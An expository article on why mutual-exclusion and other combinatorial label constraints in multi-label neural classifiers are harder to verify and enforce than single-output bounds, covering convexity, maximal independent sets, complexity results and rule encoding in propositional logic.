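# Combinatorial Properties in Classification: Why Constraints over Many Label Pairs Are Harder to Enforce than Single-Output Constraints

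## Labels, scores and the constraints placed on them

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns labels from a fixed list to an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record. Many classifiers assign exactly one label. A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each label applies, so it can assign none or several, as when a photograph contains both a dog and a car or a gene has four functions.

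Developers often know beforehand that some labels should not appear together. For example, if two drugs are dangerous in combination, a system that recommends prescriptions should never output both. Developers can express this knowledge as a constraint on the classifier. A constraint that links the yes-or-no answers for several labels is harder to enforce than a limit on one output, partly because of how a neural network turns numbers into labels.

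### From scores to labels

The last layer of a multi-label network produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1. The usual convention is to predict a label when its probability is at least one half. Because the sigmoid increases with the logit and equals one half at 0, this is the same as predicting the label when its logit is at least 0.

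This step handles each label separately. All labels share the network's earlier layers, so the network can learn that two labels rarely occur together, but the final step does not prevent both logits from being positive.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that picks exactly one label as a network ending in a softmax function. For each label i with score z_i, softmax divides e^(z_i) by the sum of these terms over all labels. The resulting probabilities add up to 1, so a higher score for one label lowers the probability of the rest. The classifier outputs only the label with the highest probability, so it always satisfies rules that forbid two labels from appearing together. It also cannot output two labels when both apply, which makes it unsuitable for many tasks. For example, the yeast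 dataset in *SMILE*, Francobaldi's doctoral thesis (University of Bologna, 2026), has 14 possible labels, of which an average of 4.23 apply to each example.

### A constructed example: three labels for a chest X-ray

Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays using three labels, "no finding", "effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "fracture". Two labels that a classifier must never predict together form an exclusion pair. "No finding" means that the image shows nothing abnormal, so it forms an exclusion pair with each of the other two labels. Effusion and fracture do not form one, since a patient can have both.

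The rules form an exclusion graph, with a point for each label and a line for each exclusion pair. Here the graph has three points and two lines, which meet at "no finding".

For one image the network produces the scores below. They are invented; no real model is behind them.

| Label | Logit | Probability | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no finding | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| effusion | 1.3 | 0.79 | yes |
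| fracture | 1.3 | 0.79 | yes |

All three logits are above 0, so the raw prediction contains all three labels and breaks both rules. The probabilities can add up to 2.46 because each is the probability that a separate label applies. Softmax on the same logits would give about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the classifier would output only "no finding".

Three yes-or-no labels can form eight label sets. Five of these follow the rules and are the allowed label sets: the empty set, each label alone, and "effusion" with "fracture". Removing either "no finding" or both "effusion" and "fracture" from the prediction makes it an allowed set.

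### The general form of a rule

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, a paper on training networks that provably obey rules, state every property in one form:

for every input x, Q(x) implies R(f(x)).

Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, Q is a condition on the input, and R is a condition on the output. Whenever Q holds for x, R must hold for f(x). Otherwise, the property places no constraint on the output. For a rule that applies to every input, Q is always true.

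In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined prototype networks for an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks score several possible advisories, one of which is "clear of conflict". One property requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (Q), the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (R).

The table lists four kinds of output condition. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

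| Kind of rule | Condition R on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-output bound | f(x)_i ≤ c | A recommended dose never exceeds the safe maximum |
| Linear limit on a difference | −Δ ≤ f(x)_i − f(x)_j ≤ Δ | Forecasts for two successive time steps never differ by more than Δ |
| Implication | 1(f(x)_dog ≥ 0) ≤ 1(f(x)_animal ≥ 0) | A dog is also an animal |
| Exclusion pair | 1(f(x)_u ≥ 0) + 1(f(x)_v ≥ 0) ≤ 1 | "No finding" never appears with "effusion" |

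The implication fails only when the classifier predicts "dog" without "animal", because 1 ≤ 0 is false. Francobaldi writes this rule for outputs that are already 0 or 1. The version here applies the indicator to logits so that all four rows refer to what the network computes. In the X-ray example, each exclusion pair sums to 1 + 1 = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

The words "for every input" cover all inputs in the stated domain, including ones unlike anything in the training data. A rule such as "at most one X-ray in a thousand may get both labels" does not fit the form, because it concerns a whole population of inputs. Francobaldi leaves out several definitions of group fairness for the same reason, because they compare distributions of outcomes across groups.

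Only the first two constraints in the table permit a convex set of values. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The values that satisfy an upper bound form a half-line, and the pairs of values that satisfy a difference limit form a strip between two parallel lines. An exclusion pair permits every pair of logits except those where both are at least 0. This region is L-shaped, and it is not convex because a line from one arm to the other can leave it.

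### Where the phrase "combinatorial property" comes from

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) used the phrase in the September preprint of *SMLE* and kept it in the version that the AAAI conference published the next year. They test their method on two classes of properties, linear inequalities (such as the first two rows of the table) and mutual exclusion in multi-label classification. They introduce mutual exclusion as "a much more complex (but more specific) combinatorial property". The published paper doesn't formally define the term.

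Francobaldi's thesis counts both exclusion and implication among the combinatorial properties (under the names "exclusiveness" and "inclusiveness"), and attributes the combinatorial nature of exclusion to the binary indicator in the rule. A small change in a logit normally leaves the indicator unchanged, but the indicator jumps when the logit crosses 0. The thesis also describes the indicator as equivalent to the sigmoid, which is a little loose, because the sigmoid yields a continuous probability and only the cut at one half produces a yes or a no.

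As a working definition that fits both rules, a combinatorial property is a constraint on which combinations of yes-or-no labels a classifier may predict, where one can repair a violation in more than one way. If the classifier predicts "dog" without "animal", one can add "animal" or remove "dog". The only way to repair an output that exceeds its upper bound is to lower it.

### Checking a rule and making it hold

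Verification means proving that no input in a stated domain makes the model break a property. This amounts to searching for a counterexample, which is an input x for which Q(x) holds and R(f(x)) fails. One counterexample refutes the property, but a proof has to cover every input in the domain. Finding no failures on a thousand test images is therefore encouraging, but it does not verify the property.

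Enforcement means making the model satisfy the property. Developers can train the network to satisfy it, change the network's design or correct its output afterwards. Francobaldi calls verification passive because it offers no remedy when the property fails. Enforcement through training includes verification, because the goal is a network with no counterexample, and checking whether a candidate network has one is a verification problem.

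Much of the literature on both tasks describes them as NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and small instances can be trivial. With three labels, a computer can go through all eight label sets. The 14 labels of the yeast data give 16,384 sets, which a computer can still list almost instantly. With 100 labels, the number of sets has 31 digits, which is far too many to list.

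A good method can sometimes solve even large instances by skipping most of the cases. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with counterexamples that are quick to check) for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Their collision avoidance networks each have 300 such units, so considering the positive and negative cases of every unit separately could produce up to 2^300 subproblems. Their solver proved the bound on the "clear of conflict" score for 41 of 45 networks, with about 1.5 million case splits and about 110 hours of computation in total. It ran out of time on the other four. NP-hardness is therefore a reason to expect difficulty at scale, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a particular instance of moderate size will take.

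### Pairs of labels and pairs of inputs

Exclusion pairs are easy to confuse with rules that compare two inputs, such as global robustness and individual fairness. An exclusion pair concerns two labels in the prediction for one input. Global robustness requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs receive similar outputs. Individual fairness requires, for instance, that two job applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic such as gender receive similar treatment.

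*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) calls a property a trace property if it refers to one input at a time and relational if it refers to several. All four rows of the table above are trace properties, regardless of how many labels they mention. A relational property over two inputs has the form "for all x and x′, Q(x, x′) implies R(f(x), f(x′))", so a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

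Neither kind of rule implies the other. Take a network that outputs "no finding" and "effusion" for every X-ray. It is perfectly robust and treats all patients alike, and it breaks the exclusion rule every time. A network that always outputs exactly one of the two labels, but switches between them at the slightest change in the image, has the opposite faults. (Both networks are constructed cases.)

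The difference affects how hard a constraint is to verify. To check global robustness, Katz and colleagues used two copies of the network, one for each input. This doubles the number of ReLU units, and the search is no longer confined to the neighbourhood of one known input. They succeeded only on small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes relational verification as underexplored compared with the usual task, in which one input is fixed and only its perturbed version varies. An exclusion pair needs only one copy of the network, because both labels come from the same run.

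In a continuous input space, only a classifier that never changes its answer can satisfy strict global robustness, because wherever the answer changes, there are arbitrarily close inputs with different answers. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring two nearby inputs to get the same answer only when the network is confident about at least one of them. An exclusion rule needs no such exemption, because a classifier can use all its labels and still never assign two mutually exclusive ones to the same input.

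Methods do not carry over automatically either. Francobaldi and Lombardi left properties over several examples to future work. When Francobaldi and colleagues later studied these properties, straightforward adaptations of the original training algorithm failed, and they had to redesign it. Their experiments cover monotonicity, robustness and fairness, which are all rules over pairs of inputs, so the results are not evidence about exclusion pairs.

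## Why "not both" is harder than an upper limit

An upper limit and an exclusion pair each take one short line to write down, but a plot of the scores each one allows shows how they differ. For two labels, u and v, the plot has the logit z_u on the horizontal axis and the logit z_v on the vertical axis. Each output of the network is a point in this plane, and a rule divides the plane into allowed and forbidden points.

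### Two shapes in the plane of scores

With two labels and z_u on the horizontal axis, an upper limit such as z_u ≤ c allows every point on or to the left of a vertical line. With more labels, the allowed region is a half-space. If z_u exceeds the limit, clipping replaces it with c. This is the smallest change that satisfies the limit, and it leaves the other scores unchanged. Limits on several outputs are no harder to enforce, because one can clip each output separately.

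"Not both" forbids the upper right quadrant, including its edges, so the allowed region is L-shaped. A forbidden point can move out in two ways, either left until z_u is just below 0 or down until z_v is just below 0. For "no finding" (2.0) and "effusion" (1.3), the move left has length 2.0 and the move down has length 1.3.

Taking the shorter move has two drawbacks that clipping lacks. When the two logits are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can switch which label it removes. With logits of 1.31 and 1.29, for example, it removes the second label, but if the values are swapped, it removes the first. The best move for each pair on its own also may not be the best overall, because pairs can share a label. In the X-ray example, "no finding" belongs to two exclusion pairs, so lowering it repairs both at once.

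The instability arises because the allowed region is not convex. For example, (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are allowed, but their midpoint (1, 1) is not. If a region is convex and closed (contains its boundary), every point outside it has exactly one nearest allowed point, and a small move of the outside point moves the nearest point only a little. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) uses the condition "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", whose region is the mirror image of this L, to illustrate why optimisation over either/or conditions is difficult.

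### Why the indicator is not the cause

A yes-or-no indicator doesn't make a rule combinatorial by itself, though Francobaldi's thesis suggests that it is what makes exclusion combinatorial. The simpler rule "the classifier never predicts label k" also uses an indicator and can be written as 1(z_k ≥ 0) ≤ 0. This holds exactly when z_k < 0, which is a half-space, so clipping z_k to just below 0 repairs every violation.

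Nor does the number of outputs, since a limit on the difference between two forecasts involves two outputs and is still convex.

The remaining difficulty is the either/or. "Not both" means "z_u < 0 or z_v < 0", and each of these conditions defines a half-plane. Two yes-or-no labels have four possible answers, one per quadrant, and a rule can allow any subset of them, which gives 16 rules. Ten have a convex region (author's derivation): the rule that allows nothing, the rule that allows everything, the four that allow a single quadrant and the four that allow two neighbouring quadrants. Each of the last eight fixes the answer for one label or for both. The other six rules are "not both", "at least one", "u implies v", "v implies u", "both or neither" and "exactly one". All six make the permitted answer for one label depend on the other label, and none has a convex region.

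The same holds for any number of labels. Suppose a convex region contains two answers that disagree on some labels. We can choose scores for the two answers so that their midpoint has any desired signs on those labels, by giving the score with the desired sign the larger absolute value on each label. The region must therefore contain every combination of yes and no on those labels. Now take the two allowed answers that disagree on the most labels. If a third allowed answer differed from them on a label where they agree, one of these combinations would disagree with it on even more labels, which contradicts the choice of the pair. So a rule about yes-or-no labels has a convex region only if it fixes certain labels and leaves the others entirely free.

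This explains a difference in Francobaldi and Lombardi's training method. One step looks for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that repairs a stored list of counterexamples. For linear inequalities, this is a quadratic program (a squared-distance objective with linear constraints), which a solver can finish in polynomial time. For exclusion pairs, they add a variable I_k for each label and counterexample, which must be 0 or 1, and require I_u + I_v ≤ 1 for each excluded pair (u, v). The hard part is choosing these values, because only linear constraints remain once they are fixed. The rule "never predict label k" would leave nothing to choose, since I_k has to be 0.

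### One convex piece per maximal independent set

Each exclusion pair adds its own either/or choice, so 66 pairs produce 2^66 cases. Most of these are redundant, and the exclusion graph determines exactly how many cases matter.

In graph theory, an independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. If the only rules are exclusion pairs, the allowed label sets are exactly the independent sets of the exclusion graph. An independent set is maximal if adding any other point would create a conflict. In the X-ray graph, one maximal independent set contains only "no finding", and the only other one contains "effusion" and "fracture".

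Each maximal independent set S defines a piece of score space where z_k < 0 for every label k outside S and the logits for labels in S can take any value. The piece is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces. In the X-ray example, the logits for effusion and fracture are negative in the first piece, and the logit for "no finding" is negative in the second.

The pieces together make up the whole allowed region, and no smaller number of convex pieces can do so (author's derivation):

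1. Every point in a piece is allowed, because the classifier can predict only labels from S, and no two of those exclude each other.
2. Every allowed point lies in some piece. The labels predicted there form an independent set, which one can enlarge to a maximal one, S. All labels outside S have negative logits.
3. Two different maximal sets S and T need different pieces. For each set, take the point with logit 1 on its labels and −0.5 on all others. Some label u is in S and not in T. Since T is maximal, it contains a label v that excludes u, and v cannot be in S. At the midpoint of the two points, both u and v have logit 0.25, so the midpoint breaks the rule. No convex piece of the allowed region can contain both points.

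Moon and Moser (1965), in *On Cliques in Graphs*, determined how large this number can get. They count cliques, by which they mean groups of points that are all joined to each other and that no further point could join. If one swaps joined and unjoined pairs throughout a graph, its cliques become maximal independent sets, so their result carries over. For m labels, the largest possible number is

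- 3^(m/3) if m is a multiple of 3,
- 4 · 3^((m−4)/3) if m leaves remainder 1,
- 2 · 3^((m−2)/3) if m leaves remainder 2.

Their proof changes a graph step by step, without reducing the count, until its points fall into groups. In the corresponding exclusion graph, two labels exclude each other exactly when they are in the same group. A maximal independent set therefore contains one label from each group, and the number of such sets is the product of the group sizes. For 12 labels, four groups of three give 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 = 81 sets, while six groups of two and three groups of four each give 64. Groups of three give the largest count, and each group forms a separate triangle in the exclusion graph.

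The table compares several graphs on 12 labels (author's arithmetic).

| Exclusion graph on 12 labels | Exclusion pairs | Convex pieces | Allowed label sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions | 0 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Six separate pairs | 6 | 64 | 729 |
| One label excludes the other 11 | 11 | 2 | 2,049 |
| Four separate triangles | 12 | 81 | 256 |
| Two groups of six, each label excluding the whole other group | 36 | 2 | 127 |
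| All labels mutually exclusive | 66 | 12 | 13 |

The number of pairs is a poor guide to the number of pieces. Four triangles have 12 pairs and 81 pieces, the maximum. Adding the 54 missing pairs, so that all labels exclude each other, leaves only 12 pieces. If the only pairs are those between one label and each of the others, there are 11 pairs, almost as many as in the four triangles, but only two pieces. In *On the number of maximal independent sets*, Palmer and Patkós (2022) make the role of the pattern of pairs more precise by determining the maximum number of pieces for graphs that contain at most a given number of separate triangles with no lines between them.

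The maximum is 162 pieces for 14 labels, as in the yeast data, and about 7.4 × 10^15 for 100 labels. Solving one convex problem per piece would be practical for 14 labels but infeasible for 100.

However, a problem with many pieces isn't always hard. To correct a prediction under the four-triangle rules, one can compare the four options for each triangle separately (no label, or one of three), which takes 16 comparisons in total. The 81 pieces are just the combinations of four small choices. The problem becomes hard when the choices overlap so that one can't make them separately.

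*DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes each output rule as a union of polyhedra, which are convex regions bounded by linear inequalities, and adds a layer that projects the network's raw output onto the permitted set. For a fixed input, this form can express any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". An exclusion pair, for example, is a union of two half-spaces, apart from how the boundary is treated. The method then convexifies the constraints so that the layer reduces to a linear program and gradients can pass through it.

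The most obvious convex replacement for a region is its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For the L-shaped region, the convex hull is the entire plane, so the rule would exclude nothing. If all logits lie between −B and B, the hull cuts off only the corner where z_u + z_v > B. With B = 4, it still contains the logits 2.0 and 1.3 for "no finding" and "effusion", which sum to 3.3 (author's calculation). A convex set that covers the whole region therefore admits violations, and one small enough to exclude them also excludes some legal outputs.

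### A convex condition that guarantees exclusion

A simple condition of the smaller kind is to require, for every exclusion pair,

z_u + z_v < 0.

The condition z_u + z_v < 0 guarantees that the classifier never predicts both labels, because if both logits were at least 0, their sum would be too. It is equivalent to the two probabilities adding up to less than 1. Since 1 − σ(z_v) = σ(−z_v), the inequality σ(z_u) + σ(z_v) < 1 is equivalent to σ(z_u) < σ(−z_v). The sigmoid is increasing, so this holds exactly when z_u < −z_v.

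Each pair adds one linear inequality, and the resulting region is convex however the pairs overlap. Every allowed label set remains reachable. Suppose the labels in such a set have a logit of 1 and all others have a logit of −2. An exclusion pair contains at most one label from the set, so its two logits add up to −1 or −4.

The sum condition excludes some legal scores. Logits of 3 and −1 obey the exclusion rule, because the classifier predicts only the first label, but their sum is 2, which breaks the sum condition. In a square centred on the origin, the L-shaped legal region covers three quarters of the area and the sum condition allows only half of the square, so it excludes a third of the legal area.

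Every other convex condition that enforces "not both" also excludes some legal scores. By a standard theorem, a straight line can separate any such convex region from the forbidden quadrant. The region must therefore satisfy a·z_u + b·z_v ≤ 0 for some weights a and b that are not negative and not both zero. The sum condition treats both labels equally, with a = b. With weights 1 and 4, the scores 3 and −1 are allowed again, but −1 and 1 are not. With weights 1 and 0, the condition essentially forbids the first label. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* makes this last kind of choice, under the name convex restriction. It replaces each either/or in its constraints with one of the two options, so that an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle the rest.

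The loss would be almost zero for a network that reported true probabilities. If two labels never occur together, their true probabilities for a given image cannot add up to more than 1. Logits of 3 and −1 correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, so at least one of these must be wrong. But Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) point out in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* that the probabilities from neural networks are often badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match actual frequencies. The argument also fails if the excluded labels sometimes occur together. In their experiments, Francobaldi and Lombardi exclude the label pairs that are rarest in the data, up to the rarest 60%, and some of those pairs do occur.

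Researchers who work with implications already use a condition of the same type. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, distinguish two ways of breaking the rule "A₁ implies A". A logical violation occurs when the model predicts A₁ without A. A hierarchy violation occurs when the probability of A₁ exceeds that of A. Avoiding the second kind is sufficient for avoiding the first, but not necessary, and they describe it as common practice to require this stronger condition. "Not both" is the implication "u implies not v". If one gives "not v" the probability 1 − p_v, the stronger condition becomes p_u ≤ 1 − p_v, which is the sum condition up to the case of equality. (A fuzzy-logic penalty for training measures the excess of p_u + p_v over 1.)

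The condition for implications works at any threshold for predicting a label, but the sum condition depends on the threshold of one half. If a classifier instead predicts every label whose probability is at least 0.3, two exclusive labels with probabilities of 0.4 each satisfy the sum condition, yet both are predicted.

Five of the six non-convex rules about two labels have similar conditions. Each condition in the table is convex and keeps every allowed answer reachable (author's derivation).

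| Rule | Allowed answers | Sufficient convex condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not both | neither, u alone, v alone | z_u + z_v < 0 |
| At least one | u alone, v alone, both | z_u + z_v ≥ 0 |
| u implies v | neither, v alone, both | z_u ≤ z_v |
| v implies u | neither, u alone, both | z_v ≤ z_u |
| Both or neither | neither, both | z_u = z_v |
| Exactly one | u alone, v alone | none |

For "exactly one", the allowed region consists of two opposite quadrants. On a straight line from a point with "u alone" to a point with "v alone", z_u has to become negative and z_v has to reach 0. If z_u becomes negative first, part of the line has neither label. Otherwise, at least one point has both, because a logit of 0 counts as a yes. Every such line therefore leaves the allowed region, so a convex condition that guarantees the rule has to rule out one of the labels.

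### What happens between two exclusive labels

The same obstacle appears when one moves through the inputs of a network instead of through its scores. Assume that the input domain is connected, meaning that it consists of a single piece. A box in which each pixel's brightness can be any number between 0 and 1 is connected. Assume also that the logits are continuous functions of the input, as they are for networks built from ReLU or sigmoid units. Suppose that the network always obeys the exclusion of u and v, and that it predicts each label for at least one input. Then there must be inputs for which it predicts neither (author's derivation):

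1. Let U be the set of inputs with z_u(x) ≥ 0 and V the set with z_v(x) ≥ 0. By continuity, both sets are closed.
2. Because the network obeys the exclusion, U and V have no input in common.
3. A connected domain cannot be the union of two non-empty closed sets that have nothing in common.
4. Some input therefore lies outside both sets, and there the network predicts neither label.

The argument also applies to every continuous path from an input with label u to an input with label v. Both logits are negative somewhere on the path, and small enough changes to the input leave them negative. The network therefore predicts neither label along a stretch of the path, which can be very short. For example, let the input be a single number x between −1 and 1, with z_u = x − 0.1 and z_v = −x − 0.1. The network predicts u when x ≥ 0.1, v when x ≤ −0.1, and neither in between. Shrinking the gap to zero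 by using z_u = x and z_v = −x breaks the rule, because both logits are 0 at x = 0 and the network predicts both labels there.

An exclusion rule permits this gap, but under an "exactly one" rule, U and V would have to cover the whole domain. By step 3, one of them must then be empty, so the network gives the same answer for every input.

In the X-ray example, suppose a developer also requires every image to receive at least one label, so that "no finding" appears exactly when both other labels are absent, as its meaning requires. The inputs with "no finding" form a closed set, and so do the inputs with effusion, fracture or both. These two sets are disjoint and together cover the domain, so a continuous network with a separate threshold for each label could satisfy the rule only by always predicting "no finding" or by never predicting it.

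The result extends to "exactly k of m labels" for any k from 1 to m − 1. Under such a rule, an input receives a particular set of k labels exactly when all k logits are at least 0, and the inputs that do so form a closed set. No input receives two different label sets, so only one label set can ever appear.

Developers can get around this obstacle by changing the last step of the classifier. A softmax classifier with a fixed rule for ties satisfies "exactly one" for every input, because it compares the scores with each other and its answer can jump directly from one label to the other. They could also drop "no finding" as a separate output and report it whenever the network predicts nothing else. The argument does not strictly apply to digital images, because their pixels take a limited number of values, so the actual inputs are separate points rather than a connected domain. But a proof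 of compliance usually covers a continuous range of inputs, where the argument fully applies.

### How hard each task is

The shape of the allowed region explains why simple methods fail, but the amount of computation also depends on the task. Checking a single prediction is easy because it only involves looking at each exclusion pair, and 100 labels have at most 4,950 pairs. Finding some allowed label set is even easier, because the empty set never breaks an exclusion or an implication. But if other rules require at least one label from each of several groups, deciding whether any label set meets them without including both labels of an exclusion pair is NP-complete in general, since the groups and pairs can encode any problem in propositional logic.

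The next two tasks use the network's probabilities. Treating the labels as independent, the probability of a label set S is

P(S) = C · e^(sum of z_k over all k in S), where C is the product of 1 − p_k over all labels.

Because the factor C is the same for every set, the most probable allowed set is the independent set with the largest sum of logits. Finding it is known as the maximum-weight independent set problem. The total probability of all allowed sets is the sum of P(S) over them. In the X-ray example, this total is 0.16, so the network gives a probability of 0.84 to label sets that break a rule.

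Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that both tasks are intractable for exclusion pairs in general. For the most probable set, they start from minimum vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of points that touches every line of a graph. Repairing a prediction likewise requires removing at least one label from every exclusion pair in it. Labels with negative logits can be ignored, because adding them would only lower the probability. If a classifier has 1,000 possible labels but predicts only six for an image, the search covers at most 64 subsets.

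Adding up probabilities has no such shortcut, because every label contributes. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, showed that many natural counting problems are #P-complete, and therefore at least as hard as NP-complete problems. One of these problems, counting independent sets, is a special case of the present task, because if every label has a probability of one half, all label sets are equally likely, and the number of allowed sets can be calculated from their total probability.

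Ledaguenel and colleagues show how to find the most probable set under implications in polynomial time by turning the problem into a minimum cut, which means separating two points of a network by removing connections with the smallest total weight. Adding up the probabilities is still #P-hard. The minimum-cut method also finds the most probable set for any bipartite exclusion graph, which is one whose points fall into two groups with every line running between the groups. Replacing each label v in the second group with "not v" turns each exclusion "not both u and v" into the implication "u implies not v". However, counting is still hard for these graphs, and *A Dichotomy Theorem for Polynomial Evaluation* (2009) lists counting independent sets in bipartite graphs among its #P-complete problems. Counting remains hard even when each label excludes only three others.

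Other patterns make both tasks easy. If all labels exclude each other, the graph is a clique and there are only m + 1 allowed sets. The most probable one contains only the label with the highest logit, or nothing if all logits are negative, and the total probability is C · (1 + the sum of e^(z_k)). More generally, Ledaguenel and colleagues show that rules of the form "at most k" or "exactly k" are easy, because one can go through the labels one at a time and track only how many are present so far. Both tasks are therefore easy for "exactly one", even though a continuous network with separate thresholds cannot satisfy it in any useful way.

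Graphs that resemble trees are also easy. Treewidth measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for separate triangles and m − 1 for a clique of m points. According to *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* (2024), the time for both tasks grows linearly with the number of labels if the treewidth stays bounded, and exponentially with the treewidth. The X-ray graph is a tree, and its total probability is the sum of two cases. The combinations without "no finding" contribute 0.12, because the other two labels are free. The combination with "no finding" contributes 0.04, because both other labels must be absent.

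Low treewidth is sufficient but not necessary, as the clique shows. Ledaguenel and colleagues give another example, where each label stands for a possible pairing of two items and no item may have two partners. A standard matching algorithm finds the most probable set of labels in polynomial time, although adding up the probabilities of all allowed sets is #P-hard. Many current methods first translate the rules into a special type of logical circuit that makes both tasks fast. For these pairing rules the circuits can become exponentially large, so such a method can fail to find the most probable set even though the matching algorithm finds it efficiently.

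They also describe a case in which difficulty depended on how researchers encoded the problem. One group reported that existing methods scaled badly on a task of adding handwritten numbers, and proposed an approximation. Another group later found an encoding that gives an exact answer in time linear in the number of digits. Most experiments in the field are too small for this to matter, typically using ten mutually exclusive classes. Real datasets can have many more. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, or 1,860 with their parent categories, and iNaturalist has 5,089.

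Verification is a different kind of problem because the search must go through the network. The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues already covers single-output bounds. Exclusion rules add one query per pair, which makes 66 queries for 12 mutually exclusive labels and 12 for the four triangles. No pattern of exclusions removes the difficulty that comes from the network, but if the network is linear, each query is a linear program and easy to solve.

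In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. The second column refers to limits such as "never predict label k", and the last column applies only to exclusion pairs.

| Task | Limit on one label | Implications | Exclusion pairs | Easy special cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one prediction | Easy | Easy | Easy | All graphs |
| Find an allowed label set | Easy | Easy (empty set) | Easy (empty set) | All graphs, unless other rules demand labels |
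| Find the most probable allowed set | Easy (each label separately) | Easy (minimum cut) | NP-hard | Cliques, bipartite graphs, low treewidth, pairing rules |
| Add up the probability of all allowed sets | Easy (multiply) | #P-hard; easy if the implications form a tree | #P-hard | Cliques, low treewidth |
| Search all inputs of a ReLU network for a counterexample | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | None due to the graph; easy for linear networks |

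## Writing the rules down and measuring how often they are broken

Before a computer can check or enforce rules about labels, someone has to write them in a formal language. The usual choice is propositional logic, which combines yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not". *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses it to write 243 rules for a dataset of driving videos. It lists them all and reports how often six video models broke them.

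### From sentences to clauses

A literal is a label or its negation, and a clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. The rule that "no finding" never appears with "effusion" becomes the clause

¬no finding ∨ ¬effusion,

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Every exclusion pair gives a clause with two negated labels. An implication such as "a dog is also an animal" gives one negated and one plain label, ¬dog ∨ animal. A rule that requires at least one label from a group gives a clause with plain labels only. A prediction breaks a clause when all its literals are false. The complete rule set is a list of clauses joined by "and", and every rule in propositional logic has an equivalent in this form.

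A clause over k labels forbids one combination of answers for those labels, so on its own it removes one in 2^k label sets (author's derivation). An exclusion pair removes a quarter of them, while a clause with 15 labels removes only one in 32,768.

Some rules that are short in English need many clauses. "Exactly one of 100 classes" takes one clause listing all 100 labels and 4,950 clauses that each exclude a pair. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same total, 4,951, for the image dataset CIFAR-100 in its benchmark. The benchmark also includes a chest X-ray task much like the constructed example, with four findings and five severity levels. The number of findings present determines the level, with "healthy" for none. This rule can be written as 16 clauses, one for each combination of findings, plus 11 for "exactly one level", which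 gives the benchmark's 27 clauses (author's reconstruction). With 20 findings, the same approach would take over a million clauses.

### Contradictions and redundant rules

A satisfiability solver is a program that finds yes-or-no answers that make every clause true, or proves that none exist. If none exist, the rules contradict each other. Exclusions and implications alone can't cause this, because the empty label set satisfies them all, but they can make a label unusable. If someone mistakenly adds "fracture implies no finding" to the X-ray rules, the classifier can never predict a fracture without breaking a rule, because "no finding" excludes it. Running the solver once for each label, with only that label added as a clause, finds such labels.

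The solver can also find redundant rules. A rule is redundant if the other rules have no solution in which it is false. To test an exclusion pair, the solver checks whether the remaining rules still have a solution when both labels are added as facts.

The ROAD-R rule that a car cannot signal red is redundant because three other rules imply it. One allows "red" only together with one of the two traffic-light labels (one for lights that apply to the vehicle's own lane, one for all other lights), and the other two exclude "car" with each of these labels. A prediction containing both "car" and "red" therefore breaks at least one of the three. Giunchiglia and colleagues removed rules that followed from others and used a solver called RELSAT to check for redundancy, but the published list still contains many redundant rules. The same argument applies to eight kinds of road user and 15 actions,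 each paired with three colours, so at least 69 of the 214 exclusion pairs are redundant (author's check). Removing them would not change which label sets are allowed.

A solver can compare two rule sets in the same way. Bortolotti and colleagues had language models write clauses from a plain description of each of their 18 tasks, then compared the clauses with the reference rules. The best of three models in the final test, gpt-oss-120b, produced rules that allowed exactly the right label sets on 16 tasks. On ROAD-R, one of the two exceptions, its rules allowed about 3% more label sets than the reference. The other two models produced no usable result on ROAD-R. ROAD-R is the only task whose reference rules people wrote by hand as clauses. A program generated the reference rules for the other 17.

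A classifier that always obeys its rules can never predict a valid label set that the rules forbid, but it may still learn from the data to avoid an invalid one that they allow. In one task, a language model's rules allowed only 2% of the valid label sets, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell by 0.11. In another, the rules allowed 75% more label sets than they should have, and F1 fell by at most 0.03. The comparison is rough, because F1 also fell by up to 0.09 on tasks where the rules were exactly right.

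### Where exclusion pairs come from

Exclusion pairs can come from domain knowledge. Some follow from what the labels mean, as with "no finding" and "effusion", and others from facts about the world, such as that a bus cannot push a pram. These rules also apply to situations missing from the dataset.

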